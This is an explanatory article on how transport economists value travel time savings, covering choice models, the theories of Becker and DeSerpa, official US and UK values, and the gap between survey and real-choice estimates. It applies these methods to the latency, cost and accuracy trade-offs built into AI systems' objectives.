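# Translating an AI system's operational metrics into human welfare: what transport economics teaches

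## What does it mean to convert a metric into welfare?

Converting a metric into welfare means working out how a change in a measured quantity affects people, and expressing that effect in a common unit, usually money. Transport economists have done this routinely since the 1960s. They multiply the minutes that a new road or railway will save by a value per minute, and compare the result with the cost of building it. Developers of AI systems have a similar problem. They measure and train their systems on quantities such as response time, success rate and clicks, which matter because of how they affect people.

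A company that runs a question-answering service on a large language model can pay for more accuracy or more speed. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on street-level questions about West Lafayette, Indiana, such as how far apart two named buildings are by bicycle. The model got 3.1% right on its own and 99.3% right with access to map-database tools, but with the tools its answers took 0.2 seconds longer and cost 2.2 times as much. Anthropic's *Fast mode* is a paid setting that runs the same Claude model up to 2.5 times faster, with no change in its abilities. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, put its launch price at $150 per million output tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), six times the normal $25.

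Faster service costs more elsewhere in the market too. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compares firms that host openly available models. For all ten models it covers, the more expensive providers tended to be faster, but it reports no such pattern for accuracy or availability. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) describes a three-way trade-off among accuracy, cost and latency (the delay before the answer is complete). On fixed hardware, higher accuracy often requires a larger model or extra rounds of searching and reasoning, which add both delay and expense.

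The map-tool decision is easy, since hardly anyone would settle for 3% accuracy to save a fifth of a second, but most decisions are harder. Suppose that a longer reasoning step would raise a service's accuracy from 90% to 93%, add 40 seconds to each answer and cost two cents more. Someone has to decide how much money a minute is worth, and how much time or money it is worth spending to avoid an error, and neither number is in the server logs.

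### Metrics, proxies and willingness to pay

Operational metrics, such as response time, cost per answer and success rate, are quantities that a system records about its own running. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome people care about. Response time becomes a proxy when a company treats faster answers as proof that its users are better off. The International Transport Forum's *What is the Value of Saving Travel Time?* (2019) describes the value of time savings as a proxy for the ultimate economic benefit of a transport project, which includes cheaper freight, better access to jobs and stronger competition between firms.

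Welfare is how well off people are. Cost-benefit analysis measures it by willingness to pay, which is the most money a person would give up for an improvement. This can be more than the price. Someone who buys something for five dollars was willing to pay at least that much, and may have been willing to pay fifty.

Economists have two sources of evidence about how much people value their time. One is revealed preference, the choices people make when the consequences are real. Suppose a user of Anthropic's fast mode wants an answer of 10,000 tokens. If the standard service produces 50 tokens a second, the answer takes 200 seconds, or 80 seconds in fast mode at 2.5 times the speed. At the full launch price, the fast version cost $1.25 more in output tokens, so a user who chose it paid 62.5 cents for each minute saved, or $37.50 an hour. That user's time was presumably worth at least as much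 to them. A user who declined may have valued the time at less, or may have been able to do something else while waiting. Anthropic later listed fast mode for a newer model, Opus 4.8, at $50 per million output tokens. If the ordinary rate stayed at $25, saving the same two minutes cost 25 cents, which is four fifths less than before, although users' time had not become less valuable.

Stated preference evidence comes from choices people say they would make in hypothetical situations. British researchers gradually moved towards it. *Updating the Value of Travel Time* (Dekker, Batley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early British work of the 1960s relied largely on how people actually travelled to work, while the first national study, in the 1980s, drew substantially on hypothetical choices. The most recent national study, in 2014 and 2015, collected 8,623 interviews with fifteen choices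 in each. In its simplest questions, described in *New appraisal values of travel time saving and reliability in Great Britain* (Batley, Bates and colleagues, 2017), respondents choose between two versions of a recent trip that differ only in time and cost, one faster and the other cheaper. Such surveys can cover situations that no market offers, though what people say they would do can differ from what they do.

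### Cost-benefit analysis and the weight of time

Cost-benefit analysis adds up the good and bad effects of a project in money and compares the total with what the project costs. The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), an expert panel's assessment of the British government's method, sets out the procedure. Analysts forecast what will happen with and without the project, and count the difference as its effect. They value each effect from market prices where they can, and use surveys or similar techniques for effects that have no price, such as noise. They leave out activity that moves from one place to another, unless they have evidence of a net gain. They report the result as benefits minus costs or as a benefit-cost ratio (benefits divided by costs).

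The step from minutes to money is plain multiplication. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a training presentation from the US Department of Transportation, works through a road that crosses a railway on the level. Trains hold up 1,000 cars a day for an average of two minutes each, and a bridge or underpass would end the delay. With 1.52 people in each car and a value of time of $21.80 an hour, the calculation is

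2/60 hours × 1,000 cars × 1.52 people × $21.80 × 365 days = $403,155 a year.

Small time savings can add up to large sums on a large network. *Metro 3 in Brussels under uncertainty* (2025) estimates that part of a new metro line would save an average of 16.5 seconds a trip. Over 400 million trips a year, with time valued at €12 an hour, that saving is worth €22 million a year. Over 40 years at an interest rate of 4%, the study's formula gives a break-even construction budget of about €435 million, before running costs. Raising the value of time to €15 an hour increases that budget by about €109 million, to €544 million, with no change in the trains or passengers.

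That sensitivity matters because time savings often dominate a project's benefits. Batley and colleagues call travel time savings usually the largest component of the benefits that analysts can put in money, and Swärdh (2008), in *Hypothetical bias and certainty calibration in a value of time experiment*, cites an estimate that they exceed 70% of user benefits in many projects. Small (2012), in *Valuation of Travel Time*, ranks the value of time second only, perhaps, to the discount rate (the rate at which analysts mark down future benefits) among the assumptions that drive an investment analysis. The value of time can decide whether a project looks worthwhile. For all phases of HS2, a high-speed railway in England, time savings made up £48 billion of the £95 billion in benefits, and *Transport Practitioners Meeting paper*, from the consultancy Volterra, calculates that without them the benefit-cost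 ratio would drop from 1.5 to 0.7.

Time savings are not always the largest benefit, however. At the American railway crossing, seven people had died in ten years. USDOT values preventing one death at $13.7 million, so ending those deaths is worth $9.59 million a year, nearly 24 times as much as the time savings. An analyst who recorded only delay, even accurately, would have missed almost all the harm the crossing caused.

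### Getting a value of time from choices

No shop sells minutes, so economists infer their value from choices that trade time against money. The usual tool is the discrete choice model, a statistical model of how people pick one option from a short list. Small and Verhoef (2007), in *The Economics of Urban Transportation*, trace its standard foundation to the economist Daniel McFadden's work of 1973. In its simplest form, the utility of an option (how much the traveller likes it) is a weighted sum of cost and time plus a random term:

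U = βC + γT + ε

C is the cost in dollars and T the time in minutes. The coefficients β and γ are the weights, and both are negative, because people dislike paying and dislike travelling longer. The term ε stands for everything that affects the choice and that the analyst cannot observe, such as a scenic view or a bad knee. The traveller picks the option with the highest U. Since the analyst does not know ε, the model yields probabilities. If the random terms are independent of one another and all follow a certain bell-like curve, the extreme-value distribution, the chance of choosing option 1 over option 2 has the logit form:

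P₁ = exp(V₁) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂)], where V = βC + γT

Analysts then collect many choices and search for the values of β and γ that make those choices most probable.

Suppose the search gives a time coefficient of −0.05 per minute and a cost coefficient of −0.15 per dollar. An extra minute lowers utility by 0.05, and a dollar off the price raises it by 0.15. A third of a dollar therefore makes up for one minute exactly:

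value of time = γ/β = (−0.05)/(−0.15) = $0.33 a minute, or $20 an hour.

The predicted behaviour gives the same number. If a toll road takes 30 minutes, a free road takes 45 and the toll is $4, then V is −2.10 for the toll road and −2.25 for the free one. The formula predicts that 54% of drivers will take the toll road. At $8, its share falls to 39%. At $5, the drivers split evenly because the toll exactly offsets the 15 minutes saved, which works out to 33 cents a minute.

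The coefficients are meaningful here only as a ratio, because utility has no natural unit. Another group of drivers with coefficients of −0.10 and −0.30 would also value time at $20 an hour, but they would respond more sharply to any difference between the roads, because unobserved influences would play a smaller part in their choices. Small and Verhoef call such ratios marginal rates of substitution, the rates at which a person can swap one thing for another and be no better or worse off.

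The value of time comes with two cautions. First, it is a marginal quantity, which holds for small savings. In the simple model above, every minute is worth the same, but analysts often let the value vary with the length of the trip or the traveller's wage, and then a large saving needs its own calculation. Second, people who place a high value on their time tend to choose faster kinds of transport, for reasons the analyst may not see. The analyst can then conclude that a minute on the train is worth more than a minute on the bus when the difference is actually between the passengers. Data from fast mode would have the same flaw, since the people who pay for it are likely to be those in the greatest hurry.

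### The exchange rates inside an AI objective

An AI system's objective, also called its reward function, is the formula that its developers build or train it to maximise. Very often it is a weighted sum of metrics, which is the same mathematical object as V in the logit model. Suppose that the question-answering company scores each answer like this:

score = 10 × (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − 0.02 × seconds − 1 × dollars

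Dividing one weight by another gives an implied exchange rate, which is how much of one metric the system will give up for one unit of another. The formula deducts 0.02 points for each second and 1 point for each dollar, so it values a second at 2 cents and an hour at $72. It values an error at $10, or 500 seconds of waiting. The system will trade time for money at $72 an hour even if the designer picked the three weights because the training runs looked good with them and never did the division.

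We can use these rates to make the harder decision from the beginning, whether to run the reasoning step that adds three percentage points of accuracy, 40 seconds and two cents. Under the formula, the accuracy adds 0.30 points, the delay subtracts 0.80 and the money subtracts 0.02, so the system should skip the step. If we instead value an hour at $20, as the drivers did, and keep the value of an error at $10, the delay subtracts only 0.22 points and the step becomes worthwhile. The logs and accuracy figures are the same in both cases, so the decision changes only because we value the user's time differently.

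Small technical choices can change the exchange rates greatly. If an engineer starts recording delay in milliseconds and leaves the weight at 0.02, the price of an hour of delay goes from $72 to $72,000. If the designer leaves delay out of the formula, its price is zero, and the system will make a user wait any length of time to save a cent. Rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 1, a common way to make weights look comparable, makes the exchange rate depend on whatever range the data happened to have. A firm rule such as "answer within ten seconds" also implies exchange rates. It gives delay no weight up to the tenth second, and after that no gain in accuracy justifies a longer wait. In more complicated formulas, the exchange rates change from case to case, and the designer can find them by working out how much of one metric would make up for a small change in another.

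The $20 figure at least summarises what a group of drivers chose, whereas the $72 need not reflect any user's willingness to pay unless someone has set the weights using evidence about users. A transport analyst estimates weights to judge a project, and officials can question the estimate before construction begins. An AI system, by contrast, acts on its weights directly in every answer, so a mistaken value of time repeatedly affects its behaviour before anyone has reviewed it.

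## Why is a minute worth money, and how much?

In the toll-road example, drivers' time was valued at $20 an hour because they would pay that much to save an hour. To explain why people will pay for time at all, and why the figure should be $20 rather than $5 or $50, economists usually start with Gary Becker's 1965 theory of how people divide up their time.

Becker started from the fact that the things people enjoy take time as well as money. Mackie, Jara-Diaz and Fowkes, in *The Value of Travel Time Savings in Evaluation*, give the example of a prepared meal, which requires ingredients and also time to cook and eat. A person therefore has a budget of money and a budget of hours, which Becker combined into one because people can turn hours into money by working. An hour of leisure then costs whatever the person could have earned in it. People would work more if their last hour of leisure were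 worth less to them than that, and work less if it were worth more. They stop adjusting when its value equals the wage or, as Small specifies, the wage after tax.

Suppose an office worker takes home $24 an hour after tax, or 40 cents a minute, and can choose her hours. In Becker's theory, a faster train that saves her ten minutes is worth $4 to her. The value is the same whether she spends the ten minutes working or gardening, because she has already arranged her day so that a little more of either is worth the same to her.

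Becker overlooked that work can be pleasant or unpleasant, and other economists soon corrected this. If the office worker would pay 10 cents a minute to be spared the work itself, then a minute at work leaves her only 30 cents better off, and she values a minute of leisure at 30 cents too. But the corrected theory still gives every activity outside work the same value. It implies that she would be as happy to spend a minute standing on a crowded train as a minute in the garden. In fact, people spend longer than they want on some activities because they cannot shorten them, and Mackie and colleagues put most urban travel in this group.

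### DeSerpa's model

In 1971 the economist DeSerpa added the missing piece, a minimum time for each activity. A simplified version of the model has four ingredients: consumption G, working time W, leisure time L and travel time t. The person chooses them to get the most utility, within three limits:

maximise U(G, W, L, t)

money budget: G = Y + wW

time budget: W + L + t = T

minimum travel time: t ≥ m

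Y is income from sources other than work, w is the wage per minute, T is the total time available, and m is the shortest time in which the person can make their necessary trips. Leisure has no minimum here because people generally want more than they have to take.

The standard way to solve such a problem attaches a number to each limit, which measures how much utility would rise if the limit loosened by one unit. Call these numbers λ for one more dollar, μ for one more minute in the day, and φ for one minute less of compulsory travel. Write MU for marginal utility, the utility that one more unit of something adds directly. When the person has found the best plan, no small change can improve it, which gives four conditions:

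MU(consumption) = λ

MU(leisure) = μ

MU(work) + λw = μ

MU(travel) + φ = μ

The work condition adds the pleasure or displeasure of a minute's work to the utility of the pay it brings. The sum has to match a minute of leisure, or the person would change their hours. A minute of travel is different. It gives the person less than a minute of leisure would, but they cannot swap one for the other, because they are already travelling as little as they can. The shortfall is φ, so φ = μ − MU(travel). Dividing by λ, the utility of a dollar, converts this into money:

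φ/λ = μ/λ − MU(travel)/λ

The value of saving a minute of travel equals the value of a minute as a resource, minus the money value of a minute spent travelling. The resource value is what an extra minute is worth to someone who can spend it as they like. The money value of travel is what they get out of the trip while it lasts, and it is negative if they dislike it. A faster trip can therefore help someone both by giving them more time for other things and by sparing them travel they dislike.

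The work condition also shows where the wage comes in. It gives μ/λ = w + MU(work)/λ, and putting that into the result yields:

φ/λ = w + [MU(work) − MU(travel)]/λ

Becker's answer, that time is worth the wage, is now seen as a special case. Mackie and colleagues point out that it holds only if a minute of work and a minute of travel are equally pleasant or unpleasant, or if neither affects utility at all. Small therefore interprets a value of time below the wage as evidence that people dislike working more than they dislike travelling.

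The ratio of the time and cost coefficients in a choice model, such as the 33 cents a minute for the toll road, is an estimate of φ/λ, which combines both parts. Separating them takes more information, such as how people divide the rest of their time. Small cites an attempt by Jara-Díaz and colleagues to do this with samples from three countries.

Many employees cannot choose their hours, so their wage does not enter the calculation. Someone on a fixed salary for a 40-hour week earns nothing extra from a shorter commute, so a saved minute is worth the value of a minute of leisure. That value is higher than the work condition implies if the contract requires more hours than the person would like, because leisure is then scarce, and lower if the person wants more work than they can get.

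### Crowded trains, quiet trains and bus stops

The office worker's resource value is 30 cents a minute. Suppose she has to stand on her usual train because it is crowded, and would pay 15 cents a minute to avoid the discomfort. The money value of a minute on this train is then −15 cents, so saving one is worth 30 − (−15) = 45 cents, or $27 an hour, which is more than her wage.

On a quieter train she gets a seat and reads a novel or clears her messages. If a minute spent this way is worth 12 cents to her, saving that minute is worth 30 − 12 = 18 cents, or $10.80 an hour. Ten minutes off the trip would be worth $4.50 to her on the crowded train and $1.80 on the quiet one.

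The value of saving a minute can even be negative. Fowkes (2010), in *The Value of Travel Time Savings*, mentions a pleasure boat trip, which passengers would not want shortened. Some people may feel the same about part of their commute. Small cites a model by Ben-Akiva and Lerman in which workers seem not to care about reducing the first 20 minutes, perhaps because they like some time between home and the office.

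A railway could therefore help the office worker a great deal without making her train any faster. Giving her a seat on a 30-minute trip would replace 15 cents of discomfort per minute with 12 cents of enjoyment, a gain of $8.10 a trip. To help her as much through speed alone, the railway would have to cut 18 minutes from the crowded trip. Only the faster trip would show up as an improvement in its records of journey times. A seat would also make speed less valuable to her, since each minute saved would then be worth 18 cents instead of 45.

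An AI system's response time, like any metric of time, measures only how long something lasts. Welfare also depends on what the time is like and what the person could otherwise do with it. A user who must watch the screen for ten minutes in case the system asks a question loses most of those ten minutes. Another user who starts the same task just before lunch loses almost nothing, and would gain almost nothing if it took five minutes instead. A company that priced both waits at the user's wage would treat them as equal.

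Transport analysts usually count waiting and walking as worse than riding, and Fowkes gives a typical range of 1.5 to 3 times the value of time in the vehicle. For many years, British analysts used a factor of two. Mackie and colleagues defend doubling the value of waiting time. If a bus comes every ten minutes and passengers arrive at random, they wait five minutes on average, so doubling the wait amounts to adding the full ten-minute interval to the riding time, which they considered reasonable for frequent services. They were less certain about walking, because surveys often find a ratio below two, though they suspected that interviewers tend to work in good weather and miss people who have difficulty walking.

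Congestion raises the value of driving time because stop-start traffic is more stressful than an open road. The purpose of a trip can affect both parts of DeSerpa's formula. A commute is often more crowded and repetitive than a leisure trip, which makes the travelling itself worse, and commuters may also have less free time in their day. Small suggests that people with large fixed commitments have a higher resource value of time, and that this may be one reason longer trips tend to have higher values per minute, since a long trip is itself a large commitment. Another possible reason is that travelling becomes more tiresome as it goes on.

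### Time that belongs to an employer

When someone travels as part of their job, the employer pays for the time. The traditional method, the cost-saving approach, values an hour saved at that cost, which is the gross wage plus overheads such as pension contributions. This works well for a truck driver, whose job is to travel, but it needs stronger assumptions for a consultant on the way to a meeting. Mackie and colleagues list three, which they credit to the economist David Hensher: the employee spends all the saved time on productive work, would have done nothing useful while travelling, and earns exactly what their work is worth.

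Hensher proposed a formula in the 1970s that relaxes these assumptions. In the notation of Fowkes, the value of saving an hour of business travel is:

(1 − r − pq) × MP + (1 − r) × VW + r × VL + MPF

MP is what the employee produces in an hour of ordinary work. Of the saved time, r is the share that the employee takes as leisure, and p is the share that they would have spent working on the move. The productivity of that work compared with work in the office is q. VW is the value to the employee of being at work rather than travelling, and VL is the value to them of being at leisure rather than travelling. MPF is any extra output from being less tired.

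Suppose a consultant produces $60 of work an hour, and a faster train saves her an hour. She would have spent a quarter of that hour working on the train, at 80% of her usual productivity, so pq = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If she takes none of the saved time as leisure and the smaller terms are zero, the saving is worth 0.8 × $60 = $48. If she takes half the hour as leisure, and values leisure at $20 an hour more than travelling, the saving falls to 0.3 × $60 + 0.5 × $20 = $28.

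Fowkes thinks that r should be zero in practice, because wages eventually adjust to the amount of travel that a job requires outside working hours. He also argues that it is easy to overestimate the correction for work on the move, which depends on whether a shorter trip causes people to do less work. Someone with an hour of reading to do on a three-hour trip will still do it if the trip takes two and a half hours. He suggests that pq could be as high as 0.2 for long-distance rail and that zero is sensible for cars. He admits that his figure of at most 0.1 for rail as a whole is little more than a guess.

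An hour saved can also be worth more than an hour's output. Fowkes imagines a firm that has six hours of job interviews to conduct 200 miles away. If travel leaves two hours for interviews in each working day, the firm needs three trips. If the journey is 30 minutes shorter each way, it has three hours a day and needs only two trips, which saves a whole day's work and a set of fares.

Mackie and colleagues concluded that the errors roughly cancel out, and favoured keeping the wage plus overheads as the value to the employer. They added that the value to society is lower when unemployment is widespread, since a worker whose time is no longer needed may not find other work. The employer may not keep the gain, because competition can force it to pass the gain on to customers through lower prices or to workers through higher wages. Similarly, landlords may capture part of the benefit of faster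 commuting through higher rents.

### How the value compares with the wage

Theory alone cannot determine how far the value of time outside work should be from the wage. Mackie and colleagues give several reasons to expect it to be lower. Tax takes part of what people earn, and many earners share the rest with a family. Fixed working hours can raise or lower the value, as can how much people dislike travelling compared with working. Mackie and colleagues think most people dislike travelling less, which would lower the value.

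Estimates of the value of travel time broadly agree. Small puts the average value of commuting time at about half the gross wage, close to what an early study found in 1969. He draws on several reviews and on two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others), by Shires and de Jong (2009) and by Abrantes and Wardman (2011). Business travel usually has the highest values and discretionary leisure travel the lowest.

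The value of time also rises with income. Abrantes and Wardman estimated from changes over time in the UK that when incomes rise by 10%, the value of time rises by about 9%. Studies that compare richer and poorer people at one time usually find a rise nearer 5%. But half the wage is only an average. In a study by Small and colleagues, the measured variables left several times more of the variation in the value of time unexplained than they explained.

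Measurement errors can also change the average. British studies in the 1960s and early 1970s valued non-working time at 20% to 33% of the wage. The national study of the 1980s raised this to about 43% of average earnings, and a 1994 study lowered it to about a third. Mackie and colleagues suspect that the 1980s researchers mistook values per car for values per person and therefore multiplied them by the number of people in the car. With an average of 1.3 people per car, that mistake alone would turn 33% into 43%.

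### The values governments use

American officials start from income. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2025) describes a method that dates from 1997: the department takes an average hourly income for each category of travel and applies a percentage to it. A high value can therefore reflect high incomes as well as unpleasant travel. In its November 2024 guidance for grant applicants, the US Department of Transportation (2024) recommended these values, in 2023 dollars:

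| Type of time | Value per person-hour |
|---|---|
| Local personal travel, including commuting | $19.40 |
| Personal travel over 50 miles | $27.10 |
| Business travel | $33.50 |
| Walking, cycling, waiting, standing and transfers | $38.80 |
| Truck drivers | $35.70 |
| Bus drivers | $42.60 |
| Personal travel on high-speed rail that competes with air | $51.50 |
| Business travel on high-speed rail that competes with air | $83.30 |

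The department released its current guidance in December 2025. California's transportation department, Caltrans (2026), lists the new federal values as $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 an hour for travel between cities, in 2024 dollars, with waiting time still valued at double. On a local trip, a bus lane that saves a passenger five minutes of riding is worth $1.82, while more frequent buses that save five minutes of waiting are worth $3.63. California's model uses a lower value for car travel, $16.45 an hour in 2021 dollars, which is about half the state's average hourly wage of $32.94.

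The British government relies on surveys of what travellers are willing to pay. The May 2025 edition of the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts*, since revised, bases its values on the stated-preference study that Batley and colleagues describe. The guidance separates travel in the course of work from all other travel and counts commuting as non-working time, as in the United States.

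That study also led the department to drop the cost-saving approach for most business travel, partly because the approach assumed that travel time is unproductive and labour markets are competitive. The old method had produced fairly similar values. Business values now increase with trip distance, between a fixed minimum and maximum, because distance tends to rise with the traveller's income and the trip's time and cost. The May 2025 edition still valued professional drivers' time at its cost to their employer, since travelling is their work. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2025) then announced new values for road freight, for release in May 2026.

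The two governments also differ on what a minute will be worth in the future. American analysts apply the same value, after inflation, to every year of a project. British analysts raise it by 1.5% a year above inflation. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* notice on appraisal restates this rule. In a British appraisal, a minute saved 20 years from now therefore counts for 35% more than a minute saved today, before discounting.

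## Do surveys and real choices give the same value of time?

Surveys and real choices often give different values of time. On two toll roads in California, drivers' actual choices implied a value of time more than twice as high as their survey answers did. Economists call this gap hypothetical bias. Several experiments have found a gap in the same direction, while others have found no clear gap or a slight one in the opposite direction. The British government takes its values of time from a survey, so if the Californian gap applied in Britain, official appraisals would count less than half the benefit of a faster trip. Developers of AI products have a similar choice of evidence, since they can ask users what they want or watch what they click.

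### What each method can do

In a survey, the researcher sets the options. They can offer a trip that is ten minutes faster for an extra $1 in one question, charge $6 for the same ten minutes in the next, and change only the trip's reliability in a third. Because time, cost and reliability vary independently, the researcher can work out the effect of each. But respondents don't pay the toll or sit in the traffic, so a careless answer has no consequences for them.

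Real choices have consequences, but the analyst can't control the options. In *Drivers' Willingness-to-Pay to Reduce Travel Time*, Brownstone, Ghosh and colleagues (2002) studied the express lanes on Interstate 15 in San Diego, which run beside the ordinary lanes for eight and a half miles. Carpools use them for free, and people driving alone can pay a toll that changes as often as every six minutes to keep the express lanes moving. In autumn 1998, the average toll peaked at about $4 between 7:30 and 8:00 in the morning, when the lanes also saved the most time, typically about seven minutes.

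This makes it hard to separate the effects of toll and time. Suppose the toll were always exactly 50 cents for each minute saved. In the choice model, a driver who gives a weight of 0.05 to each minute and 0.05 to each dollar gains 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 units of utility by paying $4 to save eight minutes. A driver with weights of 0.125 and 0.20 gains 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 units. The model predicts the same behaviour from both drivers at every toll, although the first values an hour at $60 and the second at $37.50. The San Diego researchers could better separate the two effects because one interchange had its own entrance to the express lanes, and drivers who used it skipped a queue and saved up to five extra minutes for the same toll.

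The analyst also has to guess how much delay drivers expected. A sign showed them the toll before they chose a lane, but they could not see how bad the traffic was ahead. The researchers assumed that regular commuters knew the usual range of delays at that time of day, and estimated those delays using detectors in the road.

When the toll was higher than usual, drivers could also infer that the free lanes were unusually congested, and more of them paid. An analyst who overlooked this might conclude that drivers hardly mind paying, and overestimate the value of their time. Brownstone and colleagues included the difference between the actual and average toll as a separate variable. From the choices of 684 morning travellers, they estimated a median value of time of about $30 an hour. They warned that this might be too high, because the express lanes are separate from the other traffic and some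 drivers may have been paying for safety.

### Two toll roads in California

*Valuing Time and Reliability* (Brownstone and Small, 2004) compared the San Diego results with those from State Route 91 in Orange County, where a private company ran ten miles of express lanes. The tolls followed a timetable that varied by hour and day of the week. The price of a saved minute was much higher at quiet times than at busy ones, and carpools of three or more paid half. These differences made it easier to separate the effects of time and cost. Neither road had much public transport or a good alternative route nearby, so the choice of lane was largely independent of other travel decisions.

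Median values of time estimated from real choices were almost always between $20 and $40 an hour, typically 50% to 90% of the sample's average wage. The San Diego values tended to be higher, but reweighting that sample to match the incomes and commuting distances of drivers on State Route 91 removed most of the difference. One San Diego estimate then fell to $22, compared with about $20 on State Route 91.

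Hypothetical questions produced much lower values of time than real choices did. On State Route 91, Small, Winston and Yan estimated a median of $20 an hour from real choices and $9 from survey answers. They had real choices from 522 people and survey answers from 81, and 55 people were in both groups. In San Diego, Ghosh questioned drivers who already had the electronic tag needed to pay the toll, and obtained most of the real and hypothetical choices from the same people in the same telephone interview. The median was $40 an hour from real choices and $16 from hypothetical ones.

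An earlier nationwide survey of car commuters had produced even lower values. Calfee and Winston concluded from it in 1998 that people who drive a long way to work place a low value on their time. Their explanation was that people who do not mind driving choose to live far from their jobs. Their later paper with Stempski gave a median of $4 an hour. The Californian drivers were also long-distance commuters, yet their real choices implied values at least five times as high. Brownstone and Small allow that high prices around Los Angeles may have pushed people with more valuable time into distant suburbs, but where people choose to live cannot explain why the same group of drivers gives different values in surveys and in real choices.

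Brownstone and Small trust the real choices more. Survey values can depend heavily on the range of times and costs the researcher presents, and a planner needs to know how people will respond to an actual road. If they are right, surveys undervalue projects that relieve congestion.

Their evidence is not very precise, however. The 90% confidence interval is $15 to $26 for real choices on State Route 91 and $9 to $40 for the reweighted San Diego figure. Another San Diego estimate was $45 or $30, depending on whether the calculation allowed for uncertainty in the coefficients. Fayyaz, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Stated Choices and Simulated Experiences*, add that the survey questions did not offer drivers the same options as the road did, which could explain some of the gap. They count only four transport studies that compare hypothetical choices with choices observed in everyday life,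 and all four rely on the Californian data.

### Why drivers might pay more than they say

Brownstone and Small suggest that drivers may misjudge how much time they save. When asked, drivers on both roads typically said they saved about twice as much time as they really did. Suppose a driver pays $4 to avoid a ten-minute delay that feels like 20 minutes. The analyst, who knows the true delay, calculates a value of $24 an hour. If a survey then asks the same driver about a 20-minute delay, she again offers $4, which gives a value of $12 an hour. Her preferences are consistent, but the two methods divide the same payment by different numbers of minutes.

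This would explain a gap of the right size, but later evidence has not supported it. When Ghosh added each driver's error to the San Diego model, drivers with larger overestimates of the saving were more likely to pay, but the value of time estimated from real choices did not change. Ghosh did not test whether misjudgement affected the survey answers. *Real consequences matters* (Krčál, Staněk and colleagues, 2019) reports that Peer and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2014 and could not confirm it.

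Another possibility is that people are in more of a hurry on the day than they expect to be. A commuter who plans to use the free lanes may leave home late and pay the toll to get to work on time. She would not think of this when answering a survey, because she does not plan to be late. *Can time-inconsistent preferences explain hypothetical biases?* (2021) offers some support. It compares the values people gave to a period of time in advance, just before it began and after it ended, and finds that they valued it most just before it began. Drivers choose a lane at about that point, whereas surveys usually ask about a past or imaginary trip.

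But surveys and real choices can give different values of time even when neither hurry nor misjudgement differs between the groups. Krčál and colleagues recruited more than 300 Czech university students for evening laboratory sessions, without telling them in advance that they might have to stay late. Each student answered 80 questions, choosing each time between going home on time and waiting in return for a stated payment. The waits were either fixed at 30 or 60 minutes or varied unpredictably around those averages. For one group, the researchers picked one answer at random and carried it out. For the rest, the answers had no consequences. Everyone saw the same options at the same point in the evening, but the hypothetical value of time was 71% of the real one.

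The gap came mainly from students who had plans for that evening. Krčál and colleagues think this is because rearranging an evening takes mental effort, and people have little reason to make that effort for an imaginary wait. In support, they found that among students with plans, the gap was smaller for those who did well in a paid test of how fast they could match words to codes. They treat this test as a measure of cognitive ability.

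A Swedish study by Isacsson, which Swärdh summarises, found partly similar results. At the end of a lecture, Isacsson offered students money to stay another 15 minutes and fill in a questionnaire. Students given a real offer valued their time about twice as highly as those given a hypothetical one. In the real group, offering more money did not persuade more students to stay, which suggests that their choice depended on whether they had the time. When Isacsson removed the effect of prior plans from the estimate, the two groups no longer differed significantly. But in a second experiment, students chose between a fast bus and a cheaper, slower one a few days before a trip, when they should have been able to plan around either. The real value was again about twice the hypothetical one, so prior plans are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

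People making a hypothetical choice give up neither money nor time, and Swärdh argues that this can bias their answers in either direction. They will offer too much to save an hour if they forget how short of money they are, and too little if they forget what else they have to do. In surveys about environmental protection and other public goods, where time is not usually at stake, people tend to say they will pay more than they really would. Forgetting the budget therefore cannot explain the low survey values in California, but it can explain why other studies find smaller gaps or gaps in the opposite direction.

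Some respondents may also be protesting against tolls. A driver who objects to toll roads on principle can reject every toll in a survey without consequence, but still pay one when she is late for work. That would lower the survey value, but it cannot explain the Czech result, because nobody there had to pay a toll. The students are also unlikely to have given low values to influence policy because, as Krčál and colleagues point out, people in such studies do not usually know how their answers will be used.

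Of these explanations, forgotten plans have the best experimental support. Being in a hurry on the day could widen the gap on a real road, where people choose at the last moment. Misjudged delays have the weakest support, even though drivers clearly misjudge them.

### Attempts to close the gap

Swärdh tested a remedy called certainty calibration, which uses a follow-up question to identify unreliable answers. At a university in Stockholm, 160 students had agreed to spend an hour filling in questionnaires for 100 Swedish crowns, about €10.50. Early in the session, they received an offer to leave 45 minutes before the end if they gave up 10, 30 or 50 crowns of their pay. The offer was real for 75 of them and hypothetical for 85. All had set the hour aside, so none had to cancel other plans to stay.

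Five students (7%) accepted a real offer, and eleven (13%) accepted a hypothetical one. The difference was in the opposite direction from California's, but small enough to be due to chance. Swärdh then asked the hypothetical group whether they were completely certain that they would make the same choice for real. Of the 60 who were certain, 10% had accepted, close to the real rate, compared with 20% of the 25 who were not. After adjusting for the size of the offer and the students' characteristics, Swärdh found a significant bias among uncertain students but not among certain ones.

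Only 16 students accepted the offer, so this is weak evidence. Some may also have refused because they had already made the trip to the experiment. More importantly, the method corrected answers that were too high, and it may not help when people forget their plans and give values that are too low, because they could be completely certain of those answers. Swärdh recommended testing it in that situation too.

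In the Czech experiment, Krčál and colleagues gave some students in the hypothetical group 50 crowns, with a note saying the money was meant to make them consider their choices carefully, but this did not shrink the gap. Another common remedy is to base the questions on a trip the respondent knows, as the British national survey does. Krčál and colleagues cite an experiment by Hultkrantz and Savsin suggesting that this may do little to reduce the bias and could even make it worse.

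Other researchers have tried to observe real and hypothetical choices by the same people. In Sydney, Fifer, Rose and Greaves compared drivers' survey answers with GPS records of their driving. Fayyaz and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that people depart from their stated choices when they face the same situation in real life. GPS accurately records where and when people drive, but researchers have little control over the options those drivers face.

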